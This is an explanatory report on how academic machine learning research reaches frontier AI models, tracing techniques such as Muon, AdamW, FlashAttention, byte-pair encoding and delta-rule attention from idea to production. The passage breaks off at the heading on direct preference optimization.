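# How academic machine learning research contributes to progress in frontier AI models

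## What academic research is and how a technique reaches a frontier model

Academic machine learning research is the study of learning algorithms by people who work at universities or public research institutes. Frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given date, come from companies such as OpenAI, which released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. These companies still rely on methods, software, tests and staff that came partly from universities. A forecaster of AI progress therefore has to estimate how much slower or faster frontier models would improve if academic output halved or doubled. The answer depends heavily on what the companies would have done on their own.

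### What goes into a frontier model

A language model starts as a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (its parameters, or weights). In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, the developer feeds the network trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts the weights after each batch so that the network predicts the next token a little better. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on examples of instructions carried out properly, on people's preferences between rival answers, or on problems whose solutions a program can check. Inference is running the finished model for its users. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a proposed catalogue of the tasks in AI research, warns that real training is much messier than "pretraining plus post-training", but the division is good enough for sorting techniques.

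Progress has three inputs: compute, data and algorithms. Compute is the amount of arithmetic done in training. Researchers count it in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single operation on decimal numbers. Data covers the text and the work of filtering, mixing and generating it. Algorithms are the methods for laying out the network, adjusting its weights and spreading the work over thousands of chips.

Improvements in methods can be measured in compute. If an old method needs C FLOP to reach some level of capability and a new one needs C/g, then g is the compute-equivalent gain, and adopting the new method is like multiplying the compute budget by g. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute required for a fixed level of capability. Epoch AI points out in a newsletter that the name is slightly misleading, because better data may account for most of the fall. Some methods have scale-dependent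 gains, meaning that g grows or shrinks as training gets bigger, so a result from a small model may be a poor guide to the gain on a large one. A new technique therefore has to pass through several stages before a company will risk a large training run on it.

### From idea to production run

Muon is a convenient technique to follow because its history is unusually public, though unlike most ideas it succeeded. It is an optimizer, the rule that uses a model's errors to adjust its weights. The usual optimizer, AdamW, sets the size of each weight's change separately, while Muon handles a whole matrix of weights at once. It keeps a running total M of recent gradients (the directions in which the error changes fastest), in which older gradients fade. This matrix factors as M = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the strengths of the separate directions. Muon drops Σ and uses UVᵀ, so all directions count equally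 and a few strong ones cannot dominate the learning.

An exact factorisation at every step would be slow. Muon approximates it by scaling M down to a matrix X and then repeating one line five times:

X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X, with a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750, c = 2.0315.

This needs only matrix multiplication, which graphics processors (GPUs) do very fast. Numerical analysts had published iterations of this family by the early 1970s, and engineers had applied related optimizers such as Shampoo to neural networks for about a decade, according to NVIDIA, the chip maker. So the idea stage took a few people's time and drew on a lot of old mathematics. People can do this work at a university, at a company or independently. Inside the companies, too, ideas have come mainly from people. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) relays OpenAI's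 finding that its pretraining researchers credited humans with every core idea they named in GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some described ideas they had developed in conversation with Codex, the company's coding assistant.

The small experiment happened at the same time, because Muon grew out of a contest. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a 124-million-parameter copy of GPT-2 to a fixed error fastest on eight H100 GPUs. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025) puts the starting time at 45 minutes, or six GPU-hours, and the January 2025 record at three minutes, after many changes including Muon. According to Muon's page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, Muon itself improved the speed record by a factor of 1.35. The page also reports training a model to the level of the larger GPT-2 XL for $175 of compute, which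 a doctoral student can afford.

Small experiments may not be reliable evidence. varunneal, who writes about the speedrun, quotes Muon's lead author, Keller Jordan, as seeing no relationship between publishing good-looking results for an optimizer and the optimizer actually working: "I only trust speedruns." His view is understandable, because speedrun competitors have more reason than a paper's author to tune the method they want to beat.

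Development becomes expensive when a technique is tested at increasing scale. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) tested Muon this way at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as described in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*. At first, they found that its advantage over AdamW shrank as models and datasets grew. The weights kept growing until they were too large for the model's 16-bit number format to represent precisely. The team ran an ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one component to measure its effect. They trained an 800-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens with AdamW, with plain Muon, and with Muon plus weight decay, a standard method that pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. Muon with weight decay performed best. The team also found that the typical size of Muon's updates depended on the shape of the matrix, so they rescaled the updates to match AdamW's,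 which let them reuse the learning rate they had already tuned.

With both fixes, Muon needed about 52% of AdamW's training FLOP to reach the same performance, a compute-equivalent gain of roughly 1.9. Moonshot then trained a 16-billion-parameter model, Moonlight, on 5.7 trillion tokens. Moonlight uses about 3 billion of its parameters on each token, so by the usual estimate of six FLOP per active parameter per token, its training took around 10²³ FLOP, about two hundred times as much as the 800-million-parameter test. Few university groups could pay for the larger runs in a series like this.

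OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) is the fullest description by a frontier developer of the stages after that. It presents much of AI research as work with the single goal of getting improvements into a core model. Researchers design improvements, write evaluations to judge them, build the infrastructure to test them at scale, catch bugs and misaligned behaviour during training, and integrate the successful ones into a core training run. A failure at any of these steps can delay all the others.

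Integrating a new technique into a large training system can take substantial engineering, as the Muon optimizer shows. AdamW treats each weight separately, so engineers can split its records across GPUs, but Muon needs the whole matrix to compute an update. Liu and colleagues had to write a version that gathers the pieces, computes the full update and then discards the parts that each GPU does not need. *Dion* (2025), which proposes a competing optimizer, estimated the extra computation for a run like that of Meta's Llama 3 405B, with 15.6 trillion tokens and about a million optimization steps. With the existing code, one group of matrices would add around 24 seconds per step, or nine months over the whole run. The theoretical overhead was 0.5% if no GPU repeated another's work. A team proposing a rival optimizer had some interest in a large number, and companies did go on to train very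 large models with Muon. But engineers had to adapt it first, and that was not the kind of work that earns a doctorate. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, observe that large clusters need dedicated staff, while individuals or small teams do most PhD research.

The last stage is the production run, which only companies and a few very well funded institutes can attempt. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) puts pretraining at millions of GPU-hours, whereas the speedrun began at six. Llama 3 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the six-FLOP rule, nearly four hundred times as much as Moonlight. Developers have used Muon to train Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, which are all open-weight models (anyone can download the trained parameters).

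Research continues after this point too. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* tested models from 77 million to 2.8 billion parameters and found that the strengths in Σ shrink as models grow, in some late layers almost in inverse proportion to model size. Muon's five-step approximation is inaccurate for very small strengths, and DeepSeek-V4 uses a more accurate ten-step version. Frontier models are much larger than those tested, so the trend may not hold for them, but DeepSeek's choice is consistent with it.

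As of September, OpenAI staff still set the priorities, judged which results to pursue and chose what to scale. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit once other bottlenecks ease. Its November report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), found that AI agents completed 79% of tasks without help when monitoring training runs, 35% when launching them and 25% when writing the code that serves models to users. If this continues, the later stages will need less human labour but will still need chips.

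### Who counts as academic

Muon also shows why a count of academic contributions needs rules. Jordan's *Muon optimizer*, the public code release, lists seven authors and no employers. Two of them, Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse, were at MIT, but others were not. Besiroglu and colleagues sort research teams into academia, industry, collaboration and other, which is a sensible start, but the cases below need finer distinctions. This report classifies each contribution by where its authors worked when they did the research, regardless of where they went later.

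| Case | Count it as | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| All authors at universities or public research institutes | Academic | This includes state-backed laboratories with large budgets, such as China's BAAI |
| Academics together with company, non-profit or independent authors | Mixed | Author lists rarely reveal who did what |
| Student on a company internship | Industry, or mixed if a university supervisor is also an author | The company usually supplies the problem and the chips |
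| Professor with a second post at a company | Mixed | Outsiders can seldom tell which employer paid |
| Non-profit institute such as Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI | Non-profit, in its own column | It publishes as a university does, but has engineering staff and trains large models |
| Researchers with no institution | Independent | Cuts to university budgets would not stop them |

The classification is still arbitrary. The Moonshot paper has 27 authors from the company and one from the University of California, Los Angeles, so it counts as "mixed", as Muon does, though few people would call it a university project. A fair estimate is therefore a range, with purely academic work as the low figure and academic plus mixed work as the high one.

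### Four routes into the companies

Published techniques are the most visible way for academic work to reach a frontier model. Universities also release code, datasets and benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do), which a company may use regularly without adopting any ideas from the accompanying papers. They also train researchers whom companies hire. A new computer science PhD brings years of training to an employer, whether or not anyone uses the thesis research. Besiroglu and colleagues describe joint projects between universities and companies as a route into industry for academics.

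The remaining route is knowledge of what does not work. If several groups have tried an approach and it failed, a company can use its compute on something else. This knowledge is probably useful, but its influence is very hard to trace because people rarely cite a paper that persuaded them not to try something. Jordan's complaint about optimizer papers suggests that it is also scarcer than it should be, since a literature full of good-looking results gives little information about failures.

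### The critical path

Even a useful contribution may not make the next model arrive sooner. Suppose a company must build a data centre, which takes twelve months, and develop a training method, which takes eight, before it can train its next model. If it does both in parallel, training starts after twelve months. The data centre is on the critical path, so any delay to it delays the model. The method has four months of slack, so developing it faster would not make training start earlier.

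Without the academic research the method relied on, the company might need eleven months instead of eight to develop it, and training would still start on the same day. If it needed fifteen, training would start three months late, although the method itself would arrive seven months late. Those seven months are the counterfactual delay, meaning how much later a technique would have reached frontier models had academics not published it. Training starts when the slower of the two projects finishes, so academic research changes the start date only when the method is the slower project or would be without that research.

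Real laboratories can have more slack than the example with the data centre implies. A company can train on schedule with a worse method and get a worse model, and it can shift resources when one line of work stalls. For example, OpenAI placed security restrictions on work with its Astra models in August 2026. In the following week, the GPUs allocated to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on those models fell by 59.2%, but OpenAI reports that increased use on other models offset about 85% of the decline. These figures measure GPU use, which is not the same as progress.

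### Two different shares

Arguments about academia tend to confuse the share of techniques in frontier models that came from academics with the share of academic papers that matter to frontier models. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two open-weight models whose developers published technical reports on how they built the models and how well the models scored. If, for illustration, academics had invented 12 of the 36, the first share would be a third. Besiroglu and colleagues count about 1.2 million publications in 25 subfields of machine learning. If half of those were academic, and each of the 12 techniques came from one paper, the second share would be one in 50,000.

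Both figures could be true at once, and people who quote only one of them will misunderstand each other. We also can't tell from either figure what would happen if academic output halved. If a random half of the papers were lost, about six of the 12 techniques would be lost too, and the damage would depend on how soon somebody else discovered them. If the lost half were work no company would ever have used, frontier models would improve at about the same pace.

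## Academic techniques in pretraining and in running models

Technical reports on open-weight models are the best evidence of which academic techniques developers use. Closed developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic disclose much less, so outsiders can only infer that they rely on the same methods. Byte-pair encoding, the oldest of these techniques still in common use, processes the text before training starts.

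### Byte-pair encoding

A neural network works on numbers, so developers split text into tokens and number them. A vocabulary of whole words misses new words, while a vocabulary of single letters makes every text several times longer in tokens. Byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary in between. It starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols into a new symbol until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size.

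Take the text "now low lower slow slower newer", which has 26 letters, and ignore pairs that cross a space.

1. The most frequent pair is o + w, with five occurrences. Merging it into "ow" leaves 21 symbols.
2. The most frequent pair is then l + ow, with four. Merging it into "low" leaves 17.
3. Next comes e + r, with three. Merging it into "er" leaves 14.

"Slower" is now three tokens, s + low + er. The same merges work on words that were not in the text, so "sower" becomes s + ow + er. Rare words take more tokens, but the method can always encode them. Modern versions start from bytes instead of letters so that they can encode any file. The merges shorten the sequence the network has to process, here from 26 tokens to 14.

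Philip Gage published the merging procedure, byte-pair encoding, in 1994 as a way to compress files. Rico Sennrich, Barry Haddow and Alexandra Birch at the University of Edinburgh adapted it for machine translation in 2015. Barnett lists it for both Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes keeping DeepSeek-V3's tokenizer, with a few special tokens added and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens.

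### AdamW

For each weight w with gradient g, AdamW keeps two running averages:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

It then updates the weight:

w ← w − η · m/(√v + ε) − η · λ · w

Here η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of the weight decay, and ε prevents division by zero. The full version also corrects m and v during the first steps. Dividing by √v makes step sizes similar for weights with large gradients and those with small ones.

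Everything except the last term is Adam, an optimizer from 2014. Programmers used to implement weight decay in Adam by adding λw to the gradient. With simpler optimizers, this shrinks every weight by the same fraction, but Adam also divides the added term by √v, which is roughly the typical size of that weight's gradient. Suppose two weights are equal, and the typical gradient is 10 for one and 0.1 for the other. The pull towards zero is then about λw/10 for the first and 10λw for the second, an unintended hundredfold difference. In 2017, Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter at the University of Freiburg moved the decay outside the division, so that both weights shrink by the same fraction.

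The change adds practically no compute. It mainly reduces the work of tuning, because developers can set the learning rate and the decay more independently of each other. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller DeepSeek-V4 model, with λ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ for most of the run. At these settings, the decay removes 0.0027% of a weight at each step, and a weight that received no gradient would halve in about 26,000 steps.

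DeepSeek now trains most of the parameters in this model family with Muon instead of AdamW. *DeepSeek-V4* uses AdamW only for the token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens), the output layer and some small sets of parameters. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a new block of parameters for which storing Adam's two running averages would have taken too much memory, so DeepSeek used a method that keeps only one. DeepSeek also applies separated weight decay to Muon, so Loshchilov and Hutter's correction may well stay in use longer than Adam, the optimizer they made it for.

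### RMSNorm

The numbers inside a network can grow or shrink as they pass through dozens of layers, which makes training unstable. Normalisation layers bring them back to a standard size. The older method, layer normalisation, takes a vector x, subtracts its mean μ, divides by its standard deviation σ, and then applies a learned scale g and a learned offset b:

LayerNorm(x) = g · (x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + b

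RMSNorm divides by the root mean square instead:

RMSNorm(x) = g · x/√(mean(x²) + ε)

RMSNorm is layer normalisation without the subtraction of the mean or the learned offset. Biao Zhang and Sennrich proposed it in 2019 on the hypothesis that the benefit of layer normalisation comes from rescaling vectors rather than recentring them. For example, the vector (1, 7) has mean 4 and standard deviation 3, so layer normalisation turns it into (−1, 1) before applying the learned scale and offset. The vector's root mean square is √((1 + 49)/2) = 5, so RMSNorm turns it into (0.2, 1.4) before applying the learned scale.

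DeepSeek uses RMSNorm more for stability than for the arithmetic it saves, which is small because normalisation is a tiny part of the total. The DeepSeek-V4 model also uses RMSNorm to rescale the vectors that attention layers compare, just before the comparison. The paper *DeepSeek-V4* reports that this prevents the attention scores from exploding during training.

### FlashAttention

Attention is the part of the network that lets each token draw on the other tokens in the text. Each token has a query, a key and a value, which are vectors of d numbers. The layer scores every query against every key by multiplying the two vectors together, turns each row of scores into weights that add up to 1 (the softmax), and outputs the weighted average of the values. For a text of N tokens:

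S = QKᵀ, P = softmax(S), O = PV

For a text of N tokens, the score matrix S has N² entries. A layer runs many attention operations, called heads, side by side, and each has its own score matrix. For a text of 8,192 tokens, each matrix holds 67 million scores, which take up about 134 MB in 16-bit numbers. A layer with 64 heads would need 8.6 GB to store the scores for one text.

Moving these numbers also takes a long time. According to *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022), an A100 GPU has 40 to 80 GB of main memory that delivers 1.5 to 2 terabytes per second, and 192 KB of on-chip memory beside each of its 108 processors that delivers roughly 19 terabytes per second. A standard implementation writes S to main memory, reads it back for the softmax, writes P, and reads P back to multiply it by V, so the processors spend much of that time waiting. Researchers had already published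 many approximate forms of attention that needed less arithmetic, but Dao and colleagues report that many ran no faster in practice, largely because their designers had counted FLOP and ignored memory traffic.

FlashAttention cuts the queries, keys and values into blocks. With blocks of 128 tokens, the scores for one pair of blocks form a tile of 16,384 numbers, about 33 KB, which fits on the chip. A text of 8,192 tokens has 64 blocks and therefore 4,096 tiles. The GPU computes each tile, uses it and throws it away.

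The softmax makes this difficult. The weight for a score s is eˢ divided by the sum of the exponentials across the whole row, and the GPU cannot know that sum until it has reached the last tile. FlashAttention therefore keeps a running softmax. For each query it stores the largest score so far (m), the sum of exponentials measured relative to m (ℓ), and the weighted sum of values so far (a). When a new tile brings scores s_j and values v_j, it updates all of them:

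m′ = max(m, largest s_j)

ℓ ← e^(m − m′) · ℓ + Σ e^(s_j − m′)

a ← e^(m − m′) · a + Σ e^(s_j − m′) · v_j

It then replaces m with m′. After the last tile, the output is a/ℓ. (The original version divides by ℓ after every tile, which gives the same answer.)

Suppose a query has scores 1 and 3 in its first tile and 4 and 2 in its second, with values 10, 20, 30 and 40. Powers of 2 instead of e keep the numbers simple. If all four scores are processed at once, the weights before division are 2, 8, 16 and 4, which add up to 30, and the output is 820/30 = 27.33.

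When the GPU computes this in tiles, the first tile gives m = 3, ℓ = 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 and a = 2.5 + 20 = 22.5. The second tile contains a larger score, 4, so the GPU multiplies both totals by 2^(3 − 4), which halves them to 0.625 and 11.25. It then adds the new terms, giving ℓ = 0.625 + 1 + 0.25 = 1.875 and a = 11.25 + 30 + 10 = 51.25. The output is 51.25/1.875 = 27.33, as before.

The two answers agree for any scores. By the end, each score has added e^(s − m) to ℓ and e^(s − m) · v to a, with the same final m. Both totals contain the factor e^(−m), so it cancels when a is divided by ℓ. FlashAttention uses every score without approximation, although it never stores the full matrix. Subtracting m only keeps the exponentials from becoming too large for the number format. Rounding can still cause failures, and *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) analyses such failures in FlashAttention.

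Training also needs the weights P a second time, to work out the gradients. FlashAttention stores only the outputs and the softmax totals, and recomputes each tile when the gradients need it. Dao and colleagues measured the combined effect on the attention layer of a medium-sized GPT-2 model, with texts of 1,024 tokens:

| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (billion FLOP) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
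| Main-memory traffic (GB) | 40.3 | 4.4 |
| Time (milliseconds) | 41.7 | 7.3 |

FlashAttention did 13% more arithmetic than standard attention in less than a fifth of the time. In general, for a sequence of N tokens and attention heads of dimension d, standard attention moves on the order of Nd + N² numbers to and from main GPU memory. FlashAttention moves on the order of N²d²/M, where M is how many numbers fit in on-chip memory. With d = 64, d² is 4,096, and 100 KB of on-chip memory holds about 50,000 numbers in 16-bit format. Ignoring constants, FlashAttention therefore moves about one-twelfth as much data. The paper also proves that no exact method can improve on this rate for every size of on-chip memory.

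Whole models speed up less than attention itself, because attention is only part of the computation. GPT-2 trained up to three times as fast as with common implementations, but BERT-large, an older language model, trained only 15% faster than the existing speed record. BERT-large gained less partly because its training texts were shorter, at 512 tokens, and partly because it was compared with a much better-tuned implementation. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, reports a speed-up of two to three times over standard PyTorch implementations. The extra memory that attention needs now grows in proportion to N, but the amount of arithmetic still grows with N².

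FlashAttention, an academic project by researchers at Stanford and the University at Buffalo, built on earlier work. Tiling and recomputation were established methods, and Barnett also lists a paper from about five months earlier, by Markus Rabe and Charles Staats at Google, which showed that attention does not need memory proportional to N². The Stanford group combined these ideas in a single GPU program designed to reduce memory traffic, and released the code.

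Barnett lists FlashAttention as a technique used in Llama 3. Newer models probably use it too, but this is poorly documented, perhaps because developers see little reason to mention standard software in a report. *DeepSeek-V4* does discuss a later method by Dao and colleagues, which divides one text among several of a GPU's processors. DeepSeek could not use this method because it wanted outputs to be bit-for-bit identical however requests were batched. Its engineers instead wrote two programs that add the numbers in a fixed order.

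### Ring attention

DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 accept texts of a million tokens. During training, the queries, keys, values and intermediate results for such a text can exceed the memory of one GPU, even with FlashAttention. In 2023, Hao Liu, Matei Zaharia and Pieter Abbeel at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed ring attention, which splits one text across many GPUs.

With 1,048,576 tokens and 16 GPUs, each GPU holds 65,536 tokens. It first computes attention using its own queries, keys and values. Then it sends its keys and values to the next GPU in the ring and receives a block from the previous one. After 15 transfers, each GPU has compared its queries with every key. The running softmax makes this possible because it lets a GPU add blocks to its totals in any order and get the same answer.

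The transfers can add almost no time if the GPUs send one block while working on another. Doubling the block length quadruples the arithmetic in each step but only doubles the data to send, so with long enough blocks, the transfer finishes before the arithmetic does. In language models, each token may use only earlier tokens, so the GPU with the start of the text would have little to do. Developers rearrange the tokens to share the work more evenly.

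Evidence that frontier developers use the ring itself is fairly weak. Barnett lists the paper for Llama 3 under the name "context parallelism", but his list also includes work that only inspired what a developer built. DeepSeek-V4 splits long texts across GPUs differently. Depending on the layer, it compresses every 4 or every 128 tokens into one entry, so the GPUs have much less data to send. Each GPU passes its last few uncompressed entries to its neighbour, in case a group straddles the boundary, and then all the GPUs collect all the compressed entries in one operation. Developers seem to have kept the idea of splitting the text more than the ring itself.

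### Filtering web text with a trained classifier

Most pretraining text comes from the web, and much of the web is advertising, boilerplate and spam. In DataComp-LM, a 2024 project, a large group from universities, companies and non-profit institutes compared ways of filtering web text. The group kept the model and training method fixed, so that any difference in test scores came from the data.

Its most successful filter was a simple classifier. After removing duplicates and obvious junk, the researchers trained it to tell a set of good examples from random web pages. The good examples were answers from an instruction dataset and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in plain language. The classifier averages the vectors of the words and short phrases on a page and computes a single score. This takes little enough computation to run on billions of pages. The researchers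 kept the highest-scoring tenth of the pages. In their comparisons, this beat more elaborate methods, including using a language model to judge each page.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens from the resulting dataset scored 64% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. It scored 6.6 percentage points higher than the best previous model with openly available training data and took 40% less compute to train. The comparison is between whole datasets and training runs, so the classifier accounts for only part of the improvement.

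*GLM-5* (2026), by the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes a filter of this type. The team added a DataComp-LM classifier that uses sentence embeddings (vectors that represent the meaning of a sentence) to find good pages that its standard classifiers had missed. It also trained a "World Knowledge" classifier on Wikipedia entries and examples labelled by a language model, to find pages with rare facts among text of medium or low quality. This second classifier addresses a weakness of the method, which gives high scores to pages that resemble good explanations whether or not they contain anything unusual.

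Barnett also lists the DataComp-LM paper for Llama 3, but for the practice of finishing training on a small amount of high-quality data. He classes the paper as academic, though it is mixed by the definitions used here.

### Linear attention with the delta rule

Running a model also becomes slower as the text gets longer. For each new token, a full attention layer reads the keys and values of all earlier tokens from a store called the KV cache. The cache grows with every token, and so does the time to read it.

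Linear attention replaces the cache with a matrix of fixed size, the state S (a different matrix from the scores above). Each new token adds its value v_t to the state under its key k_t, and the layer reads the state with the query q_t:

S_t = S_(t−1) + v_t k_tᵀ, o_t = S_t q_t

If keys and values have 128 numbers each, the state has 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers, about as many as a full cache holds for 64 tokens. At a million tokens, the cache for that head would be roughly 16,000 times larger than the state. However, the layer only adds to the state. If two tokens have the same key, reading with that key returns the sum of both values, and after thousands of tokens the entries become hard to tell apart.

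The delta rule writes a correction instead. The layer reads what the state already holds under the new key, subtracts it from the new value, and adds only the difference:

S_t = S_(t−1) + β_t (v_t − S_(t−1) k_t) k_tᵀ

The network computes β_t, usually between 0 and 1, from the current token to control how strongly the layer writes. Suppose the state holds 5 under a key of length 1, and a new token has the same key and the value 8. Plain linear attention would return 13, while the delta rule would return 8 if β_t is 1 or 6.5 if β_t is 0.5.

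Gated DeltaNet also multiplies the state S_(t−1) by a factor α_t between 0 and 1 before the correction, so the layer can clear out old information quickly when the subject changes. Kimi Delta Attention, Moonshot's version, uses a separate factor for each channel (each number in a key).

The delta rule dates from 1960, when Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff at Stanford used it to train simple networks. Imanol Schlag, Kazuki Irie and Jürgen Schmidhuber, at a Swiss public research institute, applied it to linear attention in 2021. It was hard to use at scale because each state depends on the previous one, while GPUs are efficient only when they can do many operations at once. A 2024 paper by Songlin Yang, then a doctoral student at MIT, and colleagues showed how to process a whole chunk of tokens with a few matrix multiplications. Yang and two NVIDIA researchers then added the fading factor. Work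 on the method has since moved further into industry, and *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) was written entirely by NVIDIA employees.

A state of fixed size cannot hold every detail of a long text, so developers keep some full attention layers. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) compared ratios from 24 linear layers per full layer down to 3, and recommended between 3 and 6. Several open-weight models now use three to one:

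- Qwen3.5, from Alibaba, alternates three Gated DeltaNet layers with one full attention layer, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to post-training. Its KV cache is about a quarter of the usual size.
- *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports Kimi Delta Attention in 36 of the model's 48 attention layers.
- Moonshot used Kimi Delta Attention in most layers of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Its one-trillion-parameter predecessor had full attention in every layer, as *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out.

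Ai2, the non-profit institute, has also trained Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) describes the model as using Gated DeltaNet in place of most attention layers.

How much the delta rule improves these models is less clear. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of Kimi K2, but this figure combines the changes in architecture, data and training. In small models from a course at ETH Zurich, *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) reports a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 15.24 with full attention, 15.08 with the delta rule and 15.03 with Gated DeltaNet. These differences are small, and the main attraction of the delta rule is that it processes long texts with less computation.

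The GLM-5 team tried Gated DeltaNet and decided against it. They replaced half the attention layers of a 9-billion-parameter model with it and trained the model on another 190 billion tokens. On RULER, a test of finding information in long texts, the model's score at 128,000 tokens fell from 75.3 to 64.0. A simplified variant that reused more of the trained weights scored 67.0 and beat the original model on a test of learning from examples in the prompt, but still lost accuracy on retrieval. The team chose DeepSeek Sparse Attention, an industry method in which a small scoring component selects which earlier tokens to attend to. In a trial on another model, this method lowered the RULER score at the same length by only 0.35 points.

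That experiment converted a model already trained with full attention. Training a hybrid from the start is probably easier, so the result does not show that Alibaba and Moonshot chose badly. But not every developer has adopted hybrids. DeepSeek-V4, for example, relies on compressed and sparse attention instead.

### Muon as a boundary case

Muon began outside both universities and large companies. Jordan published its first description on his personal website, and *When and How Does Muon Precondition?* (2026) cites it as an "online technical note". A count of only peer-reviewed university papers would leave out Muon, the most important recent change in optimizers.

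Companies training at large scale also found that attention scores could grow without limit. To prevent this, *Kimi K2* (2025) introduced QK-clip, which scales down the query and key weights when the scores get too large. Moonshot then trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike (a sudden jump in the training error). DeepSeek did not need QK-clip because it already applied RMSNorm to the queries and keys.

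The GLM-5 team found another solution while trying to recover lost accuracy. They split the large query, key and value matrices into one piece per attention head and applied Muon to each piece separately, so that different heads could change at different rates. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, this raised the score with their memory-saving form of attention from 48.9 to 51.8, compared with 53.3 for the form that uses more memory. The attention scores also stayed stable without clipping. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports using the same split for queries and keys, and cites GLM-5 and Kimi K3 as confirming its advantage.

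DeepSeek-V4's ten-step version of Muon's approximation gets its accuracy from a change of coefficients near the end. Each step changes a direction's strength from s to as + bs³ + cs⁵, with the aim of bringing every strength to 1. Jordan's coefficients raise small strengths quickly but don't make them converge to 1, since they change a strength of 1 to 0.70. DeepSeek uses these coefficients for eight steps, then uses a = 2, b = −1.5 and c = 0.5 for two steps, which keep a strength of 1 at 1. These two steps raise a strength of 0.70 to 0.97 and then to 1.00.

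### What the techniques have in common

Most of the older techniques took very little compute to test. Barnett estimates the compute used in each original paper's experiments, and the last column below compares it with the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train Llama 3 405B.

| Technique | First public | FLOP in the original paper | Fraction of Llama 3 405B's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | August 2015 | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ | 1 in 4.2 million |
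| AdamW | November 2017 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 1 in 2.2 million |
| RMSNorm | October 2019 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 1 in 280,000 |
| FlashAttention | May 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 1 in 61,000 |
| Ring attention | October 2023 | 9.7 × 10²⁰ | 1 in 39,000 |
| DataComp-LM | May 2024 | 1.3 × 10²³ | 1 in 300 |

These figures leave out failed attempts and later tests at scale, so the total compute was higher. Most of the papers used little compute, but DataComp-LM used more than a hundred times as much as any other paper in the table, and the ring attention experiments needed hardware equivalent to about 400 H100 GPUs, which few university groups could get. Industry research can also require little compute. The paper that introduced the Transformer, the architecture underlying almost all of today's language models, came from Google and used 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than RMSNorm did.

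The older techniques are also easy to adopt. FlashAttention takes the same inputs and gives the same outputs as standard attention, so an engineer can add it to a finished model without retraining. AdamW and RMSNorm take a few lines of code in a new training run, and developers apply a text filter before the run begins. Delta-rule attention is harder to adopt because developers need new programs for both training and serving. *What Broke & Why* describes a training run that crashed in the program for these layers. It also cites the hybrid design as the cause of disappointing results from speculative decoding, which speeds up a model by having a faster one draft its tokens.

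Many of the techniques deal with hardware or data. FlashAttention, ring attention and the chunked form of the delta rule fit the computation to what GPUs do well, while byte-pair encoding and DataComp-LM deal with the training text. Techniques that use hardware better suit universities particularly well when they leave the result mathematically unchanged. A group with eight GPUs can prove that its output is exact and measure the time saved. As Barnett notes, such methods need no large training run to validate them, although testing them at scale can still take a lot of hardware. Showing that a new optimizer or architecture learns better is much harder on eight GPUs, because the gain may depend on scale.

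## Academic techniques in post-training

Post-training usually takes much less compute than pretraining, and researchers can start from an open-weight model that a company has already pretrained. University groups can therefore test post-training methods on realistic models. Meta used direct preference optimization, a method developed at a university, to post-train Llama 3.1 405B, which was close to the frontier when it came out in 2024.

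### From human preferences to checkable answers

Post-training normally begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict good answers to sample requests. This requires a supply of good answers, which are often easier to recognise than to write. The RLHF Book, an online textbook by Nathan Lambert of Ai2, explains that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) arose to deal with problems that are hard to specify. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a separate network, the reward model, to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

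Companies did most of the early work on language models. In 2022, OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which relies on people's comparisons of a model's responses. OpenAI used its own reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO. Later that year, Anthropic showed that a language model could make many of these comparisons instead of people. University researchers then found a simpler way to train on comparisons. From 2024, developers put more effort into problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code, using methods from companies and from joint teams of company and university researchers.

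### Direct preference optimization

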